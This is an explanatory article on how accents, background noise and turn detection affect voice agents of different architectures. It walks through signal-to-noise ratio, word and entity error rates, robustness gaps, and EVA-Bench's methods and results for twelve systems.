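# How accents and background noise affect voice agents built as speech pipelines or as end-to-end speech models

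## Voice agents, accents and noise

A voice agent is an AI system that carries out a task for a caller through spoken conversation, such as rebooking a flight, resetting a password or agreeing a freight rate. It does this by calling software tools, which are functions that look up or change records. Developers usually build a voice agent either as a pipeline of a speech recogniser, a language model and a speech synthesiser, or as a single end-to-end model that takes in and produces audio. Callers have many accents and phone from noisy places such as streets, kitchens and cafés, and researchers have started to measure how much accents and noise impair each kind of agent.

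### From the caller's voice to the database

Suppose a caller in a café wants to move a flight to Friday. The agent asks for the confirmation code, and the caller reads out K7D2M9X4TB while an espresso machine hisses and people talk at the next table. The microphone records all of this as a single waveform, a list of air pressure measurements taken thousands of times a second. To find the booking, the agent must turn that waveform into a tool call with all ten characters correct.

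In a cascade, only the speech recogniser receives the audio, which it turns into text. The language model receives that text without the café noise or the caller's tone, pace and pauses. In most set-ups the recogniser also passes on only its most probable transcript, so a near tie between "D" and "B" may reach the language model as a plain "B". The language model puts the code into a tool call, processes what the booking system returns and writes a reply, which the synthesiser speaks.

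In *Latency, Speech Recognition and Turn-Taking in Voice Agents for Spanish Phone Negotiation*, Popoca Moran, de Avila-Armenta and colleagues (2026) played the same recordings of a Spanish-speaking haulier to two cascades and to GPT-Live, a speech model from OpenAI. In one line the haulier asks for eighteen thousand pesos and then corrects it to eighteen thousand five hundred. The cascades' recogniser dropped the word "quinientos" (five hundred) in 20 of 26 calls. Eleven of the cascades' replies showed the agent working with 18,000, and in all eleven the transcript lacked the word, so the language model was repeating the recogniser's error. GPT-Live's transcript kept the word in all 13 of its calls. Because this is one line of one script, it shows how a recognition error can reach an agent's reply but is weak evidence of how often that happens.

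A hybrid's language model takes in audio directly, including any background noise, instead of a recogniser's transcript. It writes its reply as text, which a separate synthesiser speaks. *EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues, 2026), a test of twelve voice agents, includes two hybrids.

A speech-to-speech model takes in audio and produces audio, with no separate recogniser or synthesiser. Its tool calls are still text, as Bogavelli and colleagues note, so every design has to convert the ten characters to text. A cascade does this before the language model runs. In a hybrid or a speech-to-speech model, the model that follows the conversation also converts the spoken code into characters.

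The newest systems combine elements of both designs. OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026) describes a model that listens and speaks by itself but can delegate reasoning and tool calls to a text model. In the freight experiment, the text model worked from a transcript. A caller's code can therefore pass through a transcript before it reaches the database, even when the conversation itself runs on audio.

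| | Cascade | Hybrid | Speech-to-speech model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input to the language model | Transcript | Audio | Audio |
| Lost before that point | Tone, pace, pauses, background sound | Only what the microphone and line remove | Only what the microphone and line remove |
| Source of the code in the tool call | The recogniser's transcript | The language model's own reading of the audio | The model's own reading of the audio, or a transcript if a text model handles the tools |
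| Source of the agent's voice | Separate synthesiser | Separate synthesiser | The model itself |
| End of the caller's turn | Separate detector | Separate detector | Usually a separate detector; in GPT-Live, the model itself |

The last row matters for a caller who reads a code in groups, because the pauses between groups can look like the end of a turn. Most agents use voice activity detection, which detects whether someone is speaking, and treat a long enough silence as the end of the turn. OpenAI's developer page *Voice activity detection (VAD)* lists this as the default for speech-to-speech sessions. Its sample settings use an activation threshold of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1 and a silence of 500 milliseconds. With a higher threshold, only louder audio counts as speech, which the page suggests might work better in noisy places. An alternative mode estimates from the words whether the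 caller has finished, and waits longer after a trailing "ummm".

Like a cascade, a speech-to-speech model can depend on a separate detector to tell when a speaker has finished. Uberti and Malkani (2026) explain in *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI* that OpenAI's earlier speech-to-speech models kept details that transcription loses, but still needed such a detector before they could start a reply. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026), a short pause or background noise could be mistaken for the end of a turn. GPT-Live has no separate detector. It is full-duplex, meaning it takes in audio while it speaks, and the model itself decides many times a second whether to talk or wait.

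OpenAI wrote those accounts to introduce a replacement product, but the freight experiment provides figures from outside the company on how detectors behave in cascades when the line has almost no noise. The cascade built with Pipecat, an open-source framework, needed only 0.2 seconds of silence, and its detector split the haulier's lines 513 times in 77 calls. Pipecat joined the pieces before answering, so the agent rarely talked over the haulier as a result. The cascade built with LiveKit, a rival framework, needed 0.55 seconds and split lines 43 times. However, in 31.2% of its responses, the detector classed a finished line as unfinished and delayed the reply by its maximum of 2.5 seconds. Comparisons between architectures usually compare detectors too. Bogavelli and colleagues, for example, left each system on its framework's default detector.

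### Accent, noise and other changes to the audio

*Beyond Utterance-Level Speaker Similarity* (2026) defines an accent as a speaker's or community's pattern of pronunciation, including vowels, consonants, intonation and rhythm. Everyone has an accent in this sense, so an "accented" caller in a study is one whose speech differs from the speech in the study's baseline.

The variation is systematic. Speakers of a second language often replace sounds that their first language lacks with ones it has, as *Processing changes when listening to foreign-accented speech* describes. A French speaker of English may say "zis" for "this" every time. French speakers may also confuse G and J when spelling words aloud, because the French name of each letter sounds close to the English name of the other. *Differential Effects of Educational and Occupational Cognitive Reserve on Foreign-Accented Speech Evaluation*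 lists slower speech and various disfluencies among the features of foreign-accented speech, so an accent can affect end-of-turn detection as well as word recognition.

Noise is sound from another source that adds to the caller's speech. In tests, researchers usually have the clean speech and the noise as separate recordings, so they can change the noise level while keeping the speech identical. They cannot adjust an accent this way because it is part of the speech and has no scale in decibels. Testers generally add an accent by giving the simulated caller a different voice, which may also change the pitch, speed and clarity. Bogavelli and colleagues acknowledge this limitation for their single French accent.

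Several other changes to the audio often accompany noise on a real call, but they work differently:

- Reverberation is the caller's own speech coming back off the walls. Hira, in *Audio Data Augmentation*, a programming tutorial, simulates it by convolving the speech with a room impulse response, a recording of how a room responds to one sharp sound such as a clap. Convolution gives every instant of speech a fading trail of echoes, so each sound smears into the next. *VoiceBench* (2024), a benchmark of voice assistants, varies the strength through the time that a sound takes to fall by 60 decibels after its source stops.
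- Telephone compression removes part of the signal. The common G.711 format keeps 8,000 samples a second, which leaves nothing above 4,000 hertz, and much of the difference between "F" and "S" lies up there. Popoca Moran and colleagues put all their recordings through this format, so it affected every system's input.
- Packet loss deletes stretches of audio. Ivry, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Voice Agents Under Acoustic Stress*, sketch a test in which silence replaces the word "fifteen" in a delivery address. Noise may leave a word audible, but here the word has gone, and if nothing else in the conversation supplies the number, the right response is to ask for it. They count a lucky guess as a failure.
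- Competing speech comes from another person whose words are intelligible. It can mask the caller, and it can also mislead an agent that registers every word correctly. If a bystander says "fifty" just after the caller has said "fifteen", the agent may treat it as the caller's correction.

Babble, the murmur of many people talking at once, lies between ordinary noise and competing speech. The babble recording in *Human Speech Perception in Noise* (2024) has 100 people speaking in a canteen, and single words rarely stand out in it. The caller in the café faces both babble from the room and competing speech from the next table.

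### Signal-to-noise ratio

The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) states how strong the speech is relative to the noise. Power here means the average of the squared values of the waveform, and the ratio is in decibels:

SNR = 10 · log₁₀(speech power / noise power)

At a signal-to-noise ratio of 0 dB, the speech and the noise have equal power. Each additional 10 dB multiplies the power ratio by ten, and a negative figure means the noise is stronger. At 15 dB, the default noise level in EVA-Bench, the speech has about 32 times the power of the noise. Amplitude, the height of the waveform, is proportional to the square root of power, so the speech waveform is only about 5.6 times as high. At 5 dB, the speech has about 3 times the power of the noise.

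To reach a chosen SNR, a tester multiplies the noise recording by a gain g and adds the result to the speech. Multiplying a waveform by g multiplies its power by g², so the mixture has an SNR of 10 · log₁₀(speech power / (g² · noise power)). Solving for g gives the formula behind PyTorch's *torchaudio.functional.add_noise*, a function that the recogniser benchmark *Speech Robust Bench* (2024) also uses:

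g = √(speech power / noise power · 10^(−SNR/10))

Patel, Behera and Sharma (2026), in *NOPE-HYPE*, write the same gain in terms of root-mean-square level, which is the square root of power. The gain is the speech level divided by the noise level, times 10^(−SNR/20). If the caller's speech has a level of 0.10 and the café recording a level of 0.05, mixing them unchanged gives an SNR of about 6 dB. An SNR of 15 dB requires a gain of 2 × 10^(−0.75), or about 0.36, which lowers the café recording to a level of 0.018.

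The same SNR can describe different mixtures, depending on which stretches of audio are included. *SURE-Tagger* (2026) computes the ratio only over the intervals that contain speech. Another study might average over the whole recording. If the caller is silent half the time, the silences halve the average speech power, so a recording mixed to 15 dB this way has an SNR of about 18 dB while the caller is talking. Two studies that both report 15 dB may therefore differ by a factor of two in noise power.

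The signal-to-noise ratio also doesn't describe the type of noise. Patel and colleagues trained copies of Whisper, a widely used speech model, to translate English speech into Hindi, adding a different type of noise to each copy's training audio. The copy trained with random Gaussian hiss had a word error rate of 62.7%, worse than the 57.2% from training on clean speech alone. The copy trained with recordings of twelve real environments had a rate of 55.6%. In a separate comparison using another model, adding background chatter to the training noise reduced errors slightly. These results concern training rather than calls to an agent, but they are a reason to treat 15 dB of hiss and 15 dB of café noise as different tests.

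### Word error rate and key entities

The usual measure of a speech recogniser is the word error rate. It compares the transcript with the words that the caller spoke and counts the wrong words (S), the missing words (D) and the added words (I):

word error rate = (S + D + I) / number of words spoken

Suppose the caller in the café speaks 200 words, counting each character of the code as one word. The recogniser gets only the third character wrong and transcribes the code as K7B2M9X4TB. Its word error rate is only 0.5%, but the booking system finds either no booking or a stranger's, and the task fails unless the agent notices and asks again. A second recogniser might get ten words of small talk wrong but the code right. The task would then succeed, even though the word error rate is 5%, ten times as high.

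Longer codes are more likely to contain an error. If a recogniser gets each character right 98% of the time and errors are independent, it gets a whole ten-character code right only about 82% of the time (0.98¹⁰). At 95% per character, the figure is about 60%. An agent must get key entities, which are details such as codes, names, dates and amounts, exactly right for the task to succeed, so several studies score them separately.

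In the freight experiment, the two measures diverged widely on real transcripts. The two cascades had word error rates of 6.03% and 4.93%, but error rates of 13.01% and 12.61% on amounts of money. GPT-Live's corresponding figures were 1.47% and 2.86%. Each system was tested on fewer than 150 amounts, so the error rates for amounts are less certain than those for words. Transcript errors also mean different things in the two architectures. A cascade's language model works from the transcript, so an error there is an error in its input. A speech-to-speech model may produce a transcript alongside its reply without using it, so the transcript can be wrong where the reply is right, or the reverse. Popoca Moran and colleagues dealt with this for the corrected price by classifying what each agent said back. Task completion, the share of conversations that leave the database in exactly the required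 state, is the safer measure for comparing architectures.

### Absolute and relative robustness gaps

A robustness gap is a system's score under a perturbation, meaning a deliberate change to the caller's audio, minus its score in the clean condition, where the tasks are the same and the audio is unchanged. A negative gap is a loss. If task completion falls from 80% to 60%, the gap is −20 percentage points. The relative loss divides the fall by the clean score: 20 out of 80, or 25%. With three invented agents, the two measures give different rankings:

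| Agent | Clean | In noise | Gap (points) | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 60% | −20 | 25% |
| B | 40% | 26% | −14 | 35% |
| C | 30% | 29% | −1 | 3% |

Agent A loses the most percentage points in noise, and agent B has the largest relative loss. Noise causes twenty more failures per hundred calls for A and fourteen more for B. Relative loss counts only the calls that would have succeeded in quiet, and B loses a larger share of those. Measured by the relative increase in failures, A does worse, since its failure rate doubles from 20% to 40% while B's rises by less than a quarter. None of these is the true measure of robustness. A company that handles a fixed number of calls will care most about the loss in points, and someone studying how noise disrupts an agent may prefer the relative loss. Either figure needs the score in quiet next to it, because an agent that completes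 5% of its tasks in quiet cannot lose more than five points, however badly it copes with noise.

A low score in noise is different from a large loss due to noise. Agent C completes only 29% of tasks in the café, almost as few as B, but it fails nearly as often in a silent room. The cause may be its language model or its tools, and a better microphone would hardly help. Anyone who tested only the noisy calls would rate B and C about equal. Ivry and colleagues make the same distinction and call for matched runs, in which the same agent does the same tasks once with the original recording and once with the altered copy. Agents can also give different results on identical calls, so a small gap from a handful of conversations may be chance.

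The same subtraction works for any score, but task completion alone can miss part of the problem. An agent that asks the caller to repeat the code and then gets it right still completes the task, although the caller has had to spell out ten characters twice over the noise of an espresso machine. Ivry and colleagues therefore also count extra turns. In their invented example, removing the street number cuts task success from 90% to 60% and raises the average number of extra turns from 0.1 to 0.8 per conversation.

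## EVA-Bench: how accent and noise are added and the loss is measured

EVA-Bench, which the business-software company ServiceNow released in May 2026, tests voice agents on whole phone calls. A program plays the caller and talks to the agent over live audio. ServiceNow's *A New Framework for Evaluating Voice Agents (EVA)* introduced an earlier version with 50 airline scenarios. The benchmark now has 213 scenarios: 50 calls to an airline, 80 to an IT help desk and 83 to the human resources department of a healthcare employer. The three domains include 121 software tools in total, according to ServiceNow's *EVA-Bench Data 2.0*.

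### Scenarios and the simulated caller

Each scenario specifies the caller's goal and manner, the database's initial contents and its expected final contents. A decision tree sets the caller's choices in advance. For example, a caller might accept an earlier flight if it costs less than $200 extra and otherwise decline it. Every run of a scenario should therefore end with the same database contents if the agent does its job.

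ServiceNow also gave the scenarios as text to GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, and kept only those that at least one of these models completed, so every task can be solved once the words are known. Agents can still fail a call for reasons other than mishearing, since many of those tested have weaker language models than these three.

The domains differ in how much exact detail the caller has to dictate. Airline scenarios need 3.14 tool calls on average, while healthcare scenarios need 8.7 and may involve several licence and registration numbers. Most calls begin with authentication, where one wrong character can stop the agent before it starts on the task.

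The simulated caller is itself a cascade, with GPT-5.1 between ElevenLabs' speech recogniser and synthesiser. In the airline calls, its instructions are to give details only when the agent asks, in one or two short sentences, and to say codes one character at a time. If the agent gets a detail wrong, the caller repeats it more slowly with the NATO alphabet ("C as in Charlie"). An agent that reads a code back can therefore get a second, much clearer version of it, so task completion in noise depends on both how well an agent hears and how well it recovers from mishearing.

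Bogavelli and colleagues acknowledge that this caller speaks only English, probably hesitates and restarts less than real callers do, and doesn't systematically interrupt. Even the clean calls lose some audio quality when converted to a telephone format.

### Checks on the simulated caller

A simulated caller that hangs up too early can leave the database in the wrong state through no fault of the agent. EVA-Bench therefore checks every call before scoring it and reruns any that fail the check. A program first confirms that the call ended properly, either because the caller hung up or because the agent stopped responding. EVA-Bench reruns calls with a broken connection but counts silence against the agent.

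GPT-5.2 then reads the conversation and its tool calls for five kinds of caller error:

- making requests outside the goal that change the database
- hanging up before the agent can finish
- withholding information that the agent asked for
- repeating a request until the agent carries it out twice
- departing from the decision tree

Finally, an audio model listens to the caller's side and checks whether the synthesiser pronounced the names, codes and amounts correctly. Its instructions allow differences of accent. A French-accented "G" that sounds like "J" might still fail this check, and the rerun would then remove one of the hardest accented calls.

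Across four systems, 12.0% of trials needed a rerun because of the simulated caller. Speech errors caused fewer than 4% of those reruns, though Bogavelli and colleagues don't give a separate figure for accented calls. The simulated caller's most common fault was hanging up too early, which happened in 63.9% of the 714 trials that GPT-5.2 flagged.

### The perturbation suite

EVA-Bench can give the caller a French, Indian, Spanish or Chinese accent. It can also add one of eight background sounds, at 15 dB by default: an airport gate, a crying baby, music, static, a coffee shop, construction, a New York street or road noise. A separate setting imitates a bad connection with codec compression, packet loss and changes in volume.

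Three other settings make the caller impatient, elderly and slow, or forgetful. Each persona and each accent has its own voice, so a tester can't combine a persona with an accent, but can add noise and connection faults to either. Bogavelli and colleagues deliberately keep accent and persona separate, and object that τ-Voice, another 2026 benchmark of voice agents, changes both at once. All of these settings apply only to the caller, and the agent keeps the same prompt and configuration.

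### The robustness experiment

The published experiment uses only a small part of this suite. It tests all twelve systems with a French accent, with coffee-shop noise, and with both together. Every system is tested on the same 90 scenarios, 30 drawn at random from each domain.

| Condition | Caller's voice | Background | Calls per scenario | Calls per system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Baseline | None | 5 | 450 |
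| Accent | French-accented | None | 3 | 270 |
| Noise | Baseline | Coffee shop | 3 | 270 |
| Accent and noise | French-accented | Coffee shop | 3 | 270 |

Each robustness gap is measured against the system's clean score on these 90 scenarios, which can differ from its headline score on all 213.

The French-accented caller has a different voice from the baseline because ElevenLabs doesn't consistently offer the same voice in several accents. Bogavelli and colleagues also doubted they could reliably add an accent to an existing voice, so they chose a French-accented one and had native French speakers check informally that it sounded realistic. The simulator's configuration lists a male and a female voice for each accent. The baseline male voice is labelled "Smooth, Trustworthy" and the French-accented one "Charismatic", which suggests they differ in delivery as well as pronunciation. Running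 the same scenarios with another voice in the baseline accent would show how much scores change when only the speaker changes.

The accent is also synthetic, and it may be more regular than the recorded accents in many tests of speech recognisers. ElevenLabs makes both the caller's voice and the recogniser in one of the tested cascades, which could favour that cascade. Results for French-accented English might also not hold for Indian or Chinese accents, where speakers change different sounds.

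The noise condition is a cleaner comparison because the caller keeps the baseline voice, but it covers only one type of noise at one level, presumably the default 15 dB. It can't show how quickly an agent's score falls as the noise gets louder, or whether a crying baby would lower the score more than coffee shop noise.

The combined condition shows whether the losses from accent and noise add up. If an accent alone lowers an agent's score by 10 points and noise alone lowers it by 8, a combined loss of 18 would mean that each has about the same effect with or without the other. A much larger loss would suggest that noise masks the sounds an agent needs to understand the accent.

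#### Default settings and prompts

Bogavelli and colleagues chose default turn detection to avoid favouring any system, and they expect tuning would raise scores. But the defaults differ by architecture. Six of the seven cascades and both hybrids ran on Pipecat. The seventh cascade ran on ElevenLabs' own platform, with its optional filter for background speech switched off. The three speech-to-speech models ran on OpenAI's and Google's interfaces, which have their own detectors. No cascade shared a detector with a speech-to-speech model, so the experiment can't separate the effect of noise on the detector from its effect on the rest of the system.

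The prompts differ too. The cascades' prompt includes a warning that the caller's words may contain transcription errors and an instruction to ask for clarification when something makes no sense. The prompts for hybrids and speech-to-speech models omit this because those systems receive audio. The speech-to-speech prompt adds an instruction to call tools as quickly as possible. These differences also apply in the clean condition, but the warning is likely to help most when noise garbles the caller's words. If so, the cascades' losses would have been larger without it.

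### Task completion

EVA-Bench scores task completion by comparing the final database with the one the scenario specifies. It computes a hash of each, a short string that in practice changes if any entry changes. The call scores 1 if the hashes match and 0 otherwise. The comparison leaves out the record of how the caller logged in, which is checked separately because some scenarios allow more than one valid way to log in.

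This rule needs no human or AI judge and is the same for all architectures. It gives no partial credit, so an agent that moves the caller to the right Friday flight but doesn't transfer the seat scores 0, just like an agent that never finds the booking. Some scenarios need as many as 18 tool calls, and a single error in any of them can fail the call.

### The other measures and their pass marks

Task completion is one of six main measures, which EVA-Bench combines into two composites. EVA-A covers accuracy and EVA-X covers the caller's experience.

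| Composite | Measure | What it assesses | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-A | Task completion | Whether the final database is exactly right | 1.0 |
| EVA-A | Faithfulness | Whether the agent kept to its policies, its tools' results and what the caller said | 0.5 |
| EVA-A | Speech fidelity | Whether the agent spoke names, codes and amounts correctly | 0.95 |
| EVA-X | Turn-taking | Whether the agent replied on time without interrupting | 0.8 |
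| EVA-X | Conversation progression | Whether the agent avoided repetition, forgotten details and needless tool calls | 0.5 |
| EVA-X | Conciseness | Whether the replies were short enough to follow by ear | 0.5 |

AI models judge four of the six measures: faithfulness, speech fidelity, conversation progression and conciseness. On held-out sets of 63 conversations, they agreed with human linguists about as well as the linguists agreed with each other, with a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) between 0.78 and 0.85. For the three measures judged from text, the linguists saw analyses from candidate AI judges before giving their own ratings, which may have raised the agreement. For speech fidelity, they had only the audio and the intended text.

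EVA-Bench scores turn-taking from timestamps, so this measure needs no judge. A reply that involves no tool call gets full marks if it starts between 0.5 and 2 seconds after the caller stops. The score then falls linearly to 0 at 3.5 seconds, so a reply after 2.75 seconds scores 0.5. A reply that requires a tool call gets full marks up to 3 seconds and partial credit up to 5. A turn in which the agent interrupts the caller scores at most 0.5. These limits are generous, since people typically leave a gap of only about 0.2 seconds between turns. Noise can lower the score if a detector mistakes it for speech and waits too long, or if it makes the agent start talking at the wrong moment.

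A call passes EVA-A only if it meets all three accuracy marks, and EVA-X only if it meets all three experience marks. Pass@1 is the share of calls that pass, so a scenario passed in three of five calls contributes 0.6. The robustness gap for EVA-A or EVA-X is the change in its pass@1 when accent or noise is added.

Pass marks can exaggerate a small change or hide a large one. Suppose noise lowers the turn-taking score of one call from 0.82 to 0.78 and that of another from 0.50 to 0.20. The first call goes from a pass to a fail, but the second was already failing, so EVA-X reflects only the smaller loss. Four of the seven cascades pass EVA-X in fewer than 3% of clean calls, so the average turn-taking score is a better guide to how noise affects them.

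### Mishearing and faithfulness

The faithfulness score treats the same mishearing differently depending on the architecture. Suppose a caller gives the surname Kin and the agent looks up Kim. For a cascade, the judge, Claude Opus 4.6, is given the recogniser's transcript. If the transcript contains "Kim", the agent loses no marks, because it acted on what it received. For hybrids and speech-to-speech models, the judge is given the words the caller was meant to say, so looking up Kim counts as the agent's mistake unless it asked the caller to confirm the name. The judge's instructions also hold these systems to a higher standard for asking such questions, on the grounds that a system working from audio should expect to mishear.

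This rule is defensible because the score is meant to show whether a language model behaved properly given its input. But the caller gets the wrong record either way. If noise caused equal numbers of mishearings in a cascade and a speech-to-speech model, the speech-to-speech model's faithfulness score would tend to fall more. Faithfulness gaps are therefore useful for comparing cascades with each other, but not with speech-to-speech models.

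The effect on EVA-A should be smaller. If a misheard value ends up in the final database, the call fails task completion in any architecture, so it fails EVA-A regardless of its faithfulness score. If the agent only uses the wrong name in a lookup and quickly corrects it, that counts as a minor fault on the judge's scale and scores 0.5, which still passes.

EVA-Bench measures mishearing in cascades directly, as the share of key entities that the recogniser transcribed correctly. It has no equivalent measure for speech-to-speech models, so it is easier to trace a cascade's failed task to a misheard code than to explain why a speech-to-speech model failed.

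### Testing whether a gap could be chance

In an analysis of four systems, differences between repeated calls with the same scenario accounted for 53% to 67% of the variation in task completion. Bogavelli and colleagues therefore average over several calls. For each scenario, they subtract the mean of the five clean calls from the mean of the three perturbed ones, which gives one difference per scenario. Four invented scenarios show how this works:

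| Scenario | Successes in clean calls | Successes in noise | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 3 | −0.2 |
| 2 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 3 | −0.4 |
| 3 | 5 of 5 | 3 of 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 3 | −0.2 |

The mean difference is −0.2, a loss of 20 percentage points. The researchers use a paired sign-flip test to find out how easily chance could produce a gap this large. The test assumes that if noise had no effect, each difference would be as likely to be positive as negative. Four differences have 2⁴ = 16 possible combinations of signs. The mean is at least 0.2 away from zero only when scenarios 1, 2 and 4 all have the same sign. This happens in 4 of the 16 combinations, because scenario 3's difference is zero and changing its sign doesn't change the mean. The p-value is therefore 4/16, or 0.25.

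The loss in this example is 20 points, but chance alone would produce a gap at least that large a quarter of the time. With only three nonzero differences, the p-value can't be lower than 0.25. The real experiment has 90 scenarios, which give too many combinations of signs to list, so a program draws 10,000 at random. The assumption about signs holds only approximately when one mean comes from three calls and the other from five, but averaging over 90 scenarios makes this a minor problem.

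Pairing removes differences in difficulty between scenarios, since each scenario is compared with itself. But accent, noise and the combination are all compared with the same clean calls, so if an agent happened to do unusually well in those calls, all three would appear more harmful than they are.

Bogavelli and colleagues justify using three calls per scenario by comparing three-call subsets of the five clean calls with the full set. For the median system, 97.3% of the subsets gave a task completion rate within two percentage points of the five-call rate. But each subset's calls are also part of the full set, so the rates agree more closely than they would if the three calls were new.

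#### The Holm correction

Testing three conditions gives chance three opportunities to produce a low p-value. The Holm correction compensates by multiplying the lowest of the three p-values by 3, the next by 2 and the highest by 1. No corrected value may be lower than the one before it. With invented p-values for one system's task completion, the calculation is as follows:

| Condition | Original p | Multiplier | Corrected p |
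|---|---|---|---|
| Accent and noise | 0.001 | 3 | 0.003 |
| Accent | 0.030 | 2 | 0.060 |
| Noise | 0.040 | 1 | 0.060 |

The original p-values are all below the usual limit of 0.05, but only the one for the combined condition stays below it after correction. The multiplier for noise is 1, which would leave its p-value at 0.040, but the correction raises it to 0.060, the value in the row above.

The correction covers the three conditions for one system and one score at a time. Twelve systems and eight scores (the six measures and the two composites) make 96 such groups. Even if accents and noise had no effect, up to about five of these groups could be expected to contain a false positive. An isolated significant result is therefore weak evidence, but chance is a much less likely explanation for a loss that recurs across several systems.

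## EVA-Bench: results for twelve systems

In EVA-Bench, a French accent and coffee-shop noise made the average cascade fail many more tasks, but the average speech-to-speech model only slightly more. Architecture explains only part of this difference. Task completion fell about as little for two of the seven cascades as for the speech-to-speech models, and one of the two hybrids, whose language models also take in audio directly, completed 15 percentage points fewer tasks with the accent.

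### Clean scores

Bogavelli and colleagues ran each of the twelve systems on all 213 scenarios five times, with the baseline voice and no added noise. In the table below, each cascade's name gives its recogniser, language model and synthesiser, in that order. The recognisers are ElevenLabs' Scribe, Nvidia's Parakeet, Deepgram's Nova-3, OpenAI's Whisper, Cartesia's Ink-whisper and a transcription model from Cohere.

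| Architecture | System | Task completion | EVA-A passes | Turn-taking (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade | Scribe + Gemini-3-Flash + Conversational v3 | 73.6% | 49.0% | 0.45 |
| Cascade | Parakeet + Gemma-4-31B + Kokoro | 63.7% | 40.3% | 0.31 |
| Cascade | Nova-3 + GPT-5.4 + Sonic 3 | 60.9% | 50.4% | 0.28 |
| Cascade | Nova-3 + GPT-5.4-mini + Aura-2 | 46.5% | 21.0% | 0.58 |
| Cascade | Whisper + Qwen3.5-27B + Voxtral | 41.7% | 20.5% | 0.56 |
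| Cascade | Ink-whisper + Haiku-4.5 + Sonic 3 | 37.4% | 23.4% | 0.31 |
| Cascade | Cohere + Gemma-4-26B + Voxtral | 33.8% | 20.7% | 0.57 |
| Hybrid | Gemini-3-Flash + Gemini-3.1-Flash-TTS | 67.4% | 43.1% | 0.02 |
| Hybrid | Ultravox-Realtime | 47.3% | 27.0% | 0.42 |
| Speech-to-speech | GPT-Realtime-1.5 | 73.9% | 46.7% | 0.82–0.83 |
| Speech-to-speech | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Live | 47.3% | 29.2% | 0.83 |
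| Speech-to-speech | GPT-Realtime-mini | 34.5% | 16.3% | 0.82–0.83 |

In quiet, neither architecture is clearly more accurate. The best cascade and the best speech-to-speech model each complete about 74% of tasks, and the weakest of each type completes about 34%. The task completion figures have margins of error of about 4 to 5.5 percentage points.

They differ much more in timing. All three speech-to-speech models score above 0.8 for turn-taking, and no cascade reaches 0.6. Much of the difference comes from slow replies. On turns that need a tool call, the three most accurate cascades take more than 5 seconds on average, and a reply that late earns no marks. The Whisper and Cohere cascades average less than 2.7 seconds but complete far fewer tasks. Only GPT-Realtime-1.5 passes more than 40% of calls on both composites, with 47% on EVA-A (accuracy) and 57% on EVA-X (the caller's experience).

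Results also vary a lot between identical calls. GPT-Realtime-1.5 passed EVA-A at least once in 71% of scenarios, but its estimated chance of passing five calls in a row averaged 28%.

### Average losses under accent and noise

The next table shows each system's change from its clean score on the 90 scenarios of the robustness experiment. Task completion is in percentage points, and turn-taking is on its scale from 0 to 1. An asterisk marks a change that is significant after the Holm correction. The averages are simple means of the rows above them.

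| System | Tasks, accent | Tasks, noise | Tasks, both | Turn-taking, accent | Turn-taking, noise | Turn-taking, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scribe + Gemini-3-Flash | −0.1 | −1.6 | −4.5 | +0.006 | −0.065* | −0.113* |
| Parakeet + Gemma-4-31B | −3.3 | −5.9 | −6.2 | +0.121* | −0.163* | −0.104* |
| Nova-3 + GPT-5.4 | −14.4* | −19.9* | −31.4* | −0.160* | −0.162* | −0.201* |
| Nova-3 + GPT-5.4-mini | −12.1* | −18.7* | −31.3* | −0.164* | −0.227* | −0.314* |
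| Whisper + Qwen3.5-27B | −12.8* | −19.5* | −22.8* | −0.165* | −0.281* | −0.224* |
| Ink-whisper + Haiku-4.5 | −10.9* | +0.2 | −18.3* | −0.124* | −0.056* | −0.181* |
| Cohere + Gemma-4-26B | −17.6* | −7.2* | −14.6* | −0.165* | +0.097* | +0.002 |
| *Cascade average* | −10.2 | −10.4 | −18.4 | −0.093 | −0.122 | −0.162 |
| Gemini-3-Flash hybrid | −15.2* | −0.4 | −10.4* | +0.096* | +0.060* | +0.076* |
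| Ultravox-Realtime | −1.9 | −0.4 | −9.0* | −0.015 | −0.044* | −0.087* |
| GPT-Realtime-1.5 | +4.1 | −5.5 | −9.2* | +0.014 | −0.102* | −0.049* |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Live | −0.7 | −3.3 | −2.2 | +0.028 | −0.057* | −0.078* |
| GPT-Realtime-mini | −3.9 | −4.3 | −3.2 | +0.025 | −0.069* | −0.012 |
| *Speech-to-speech average* | −0.2 | −4.4 | −4.9 | +0.022 | −0.076 | −0.046 |

On average, cascades lost about 10 points of task completion under the accent, about 10 under noise, and 18 under both (Bogavelli and colleagues report 19). The speech-to-speech models lost about 4 points under noise and 5 under both, and their average barely changed under the accent.

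The accent result for speech-to-speech models is fairly solid because none of the three changed significantly on any of the eight scores, and their changes in task completion went in both directions. Noise probably does reduce their task completion slightly. All three completed fewer tasks in noise, and two had significant losses on EVA-A, of 8.2 points for GPT-Realtime-1.5 and 6.2 for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Live. The smallest loss of task completion to reach significance anywhere in the experiment was 7.2 points, so a loss of 4 or 5 points could go undetected.

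### Exceptions in each architecture

Compared with the baseline, the Scribe cascade's task completion fell by 0.1 points with the accented caller, 1.6 points in noise and 4.5 points with both. None of these changes is significant. The Parakeet cascade's task completion fell by 3.3, 5.9 and 6.2 points in the same conditions. These changes aren't significant either, but its EVA-A pass rate fell by a significant 10.3 points with both accent and noise.

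These two cascades lost an average of 1.7 points under the accent, 3.8 in noise and 5.4 with both, close to the speech-to-speech averages. The other five cascades lost an average of 13.6, 13.0 and 23.7 points. So a cascade can be robust to this accent and this noise, even though its language model receives only a transcript. Scribe may have benefited because the same company made the caller's voice, but Parakeet had no such advantage.

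In noise alone, two cascades held up better than any speech-to-speech model. The one using Scribe lost fewer points, and the one using Ink-whisper gained 0.2. But the Ink-whisper cascade lost 10.9 points with the accent and 18.3 with accent and noise together, so an agent's performance in noise is a poor guide to how it handles an accent.

The hybrids are exceptions of the opposite kind. The Gemini-3-Flash hybrid lost 15.2 points under the accent, more than six of the seven cascades did, even though it uses the same language model as the Scribe cascade. It lost only 0.4 points under noise alone. Its loss under the accent suggests that direct access to audio is not enough to protect an agent from accents. Ultravox-Realtime's task completion did not fall significantly under either perturbation alone, but it fell 9.0 points under the two together.

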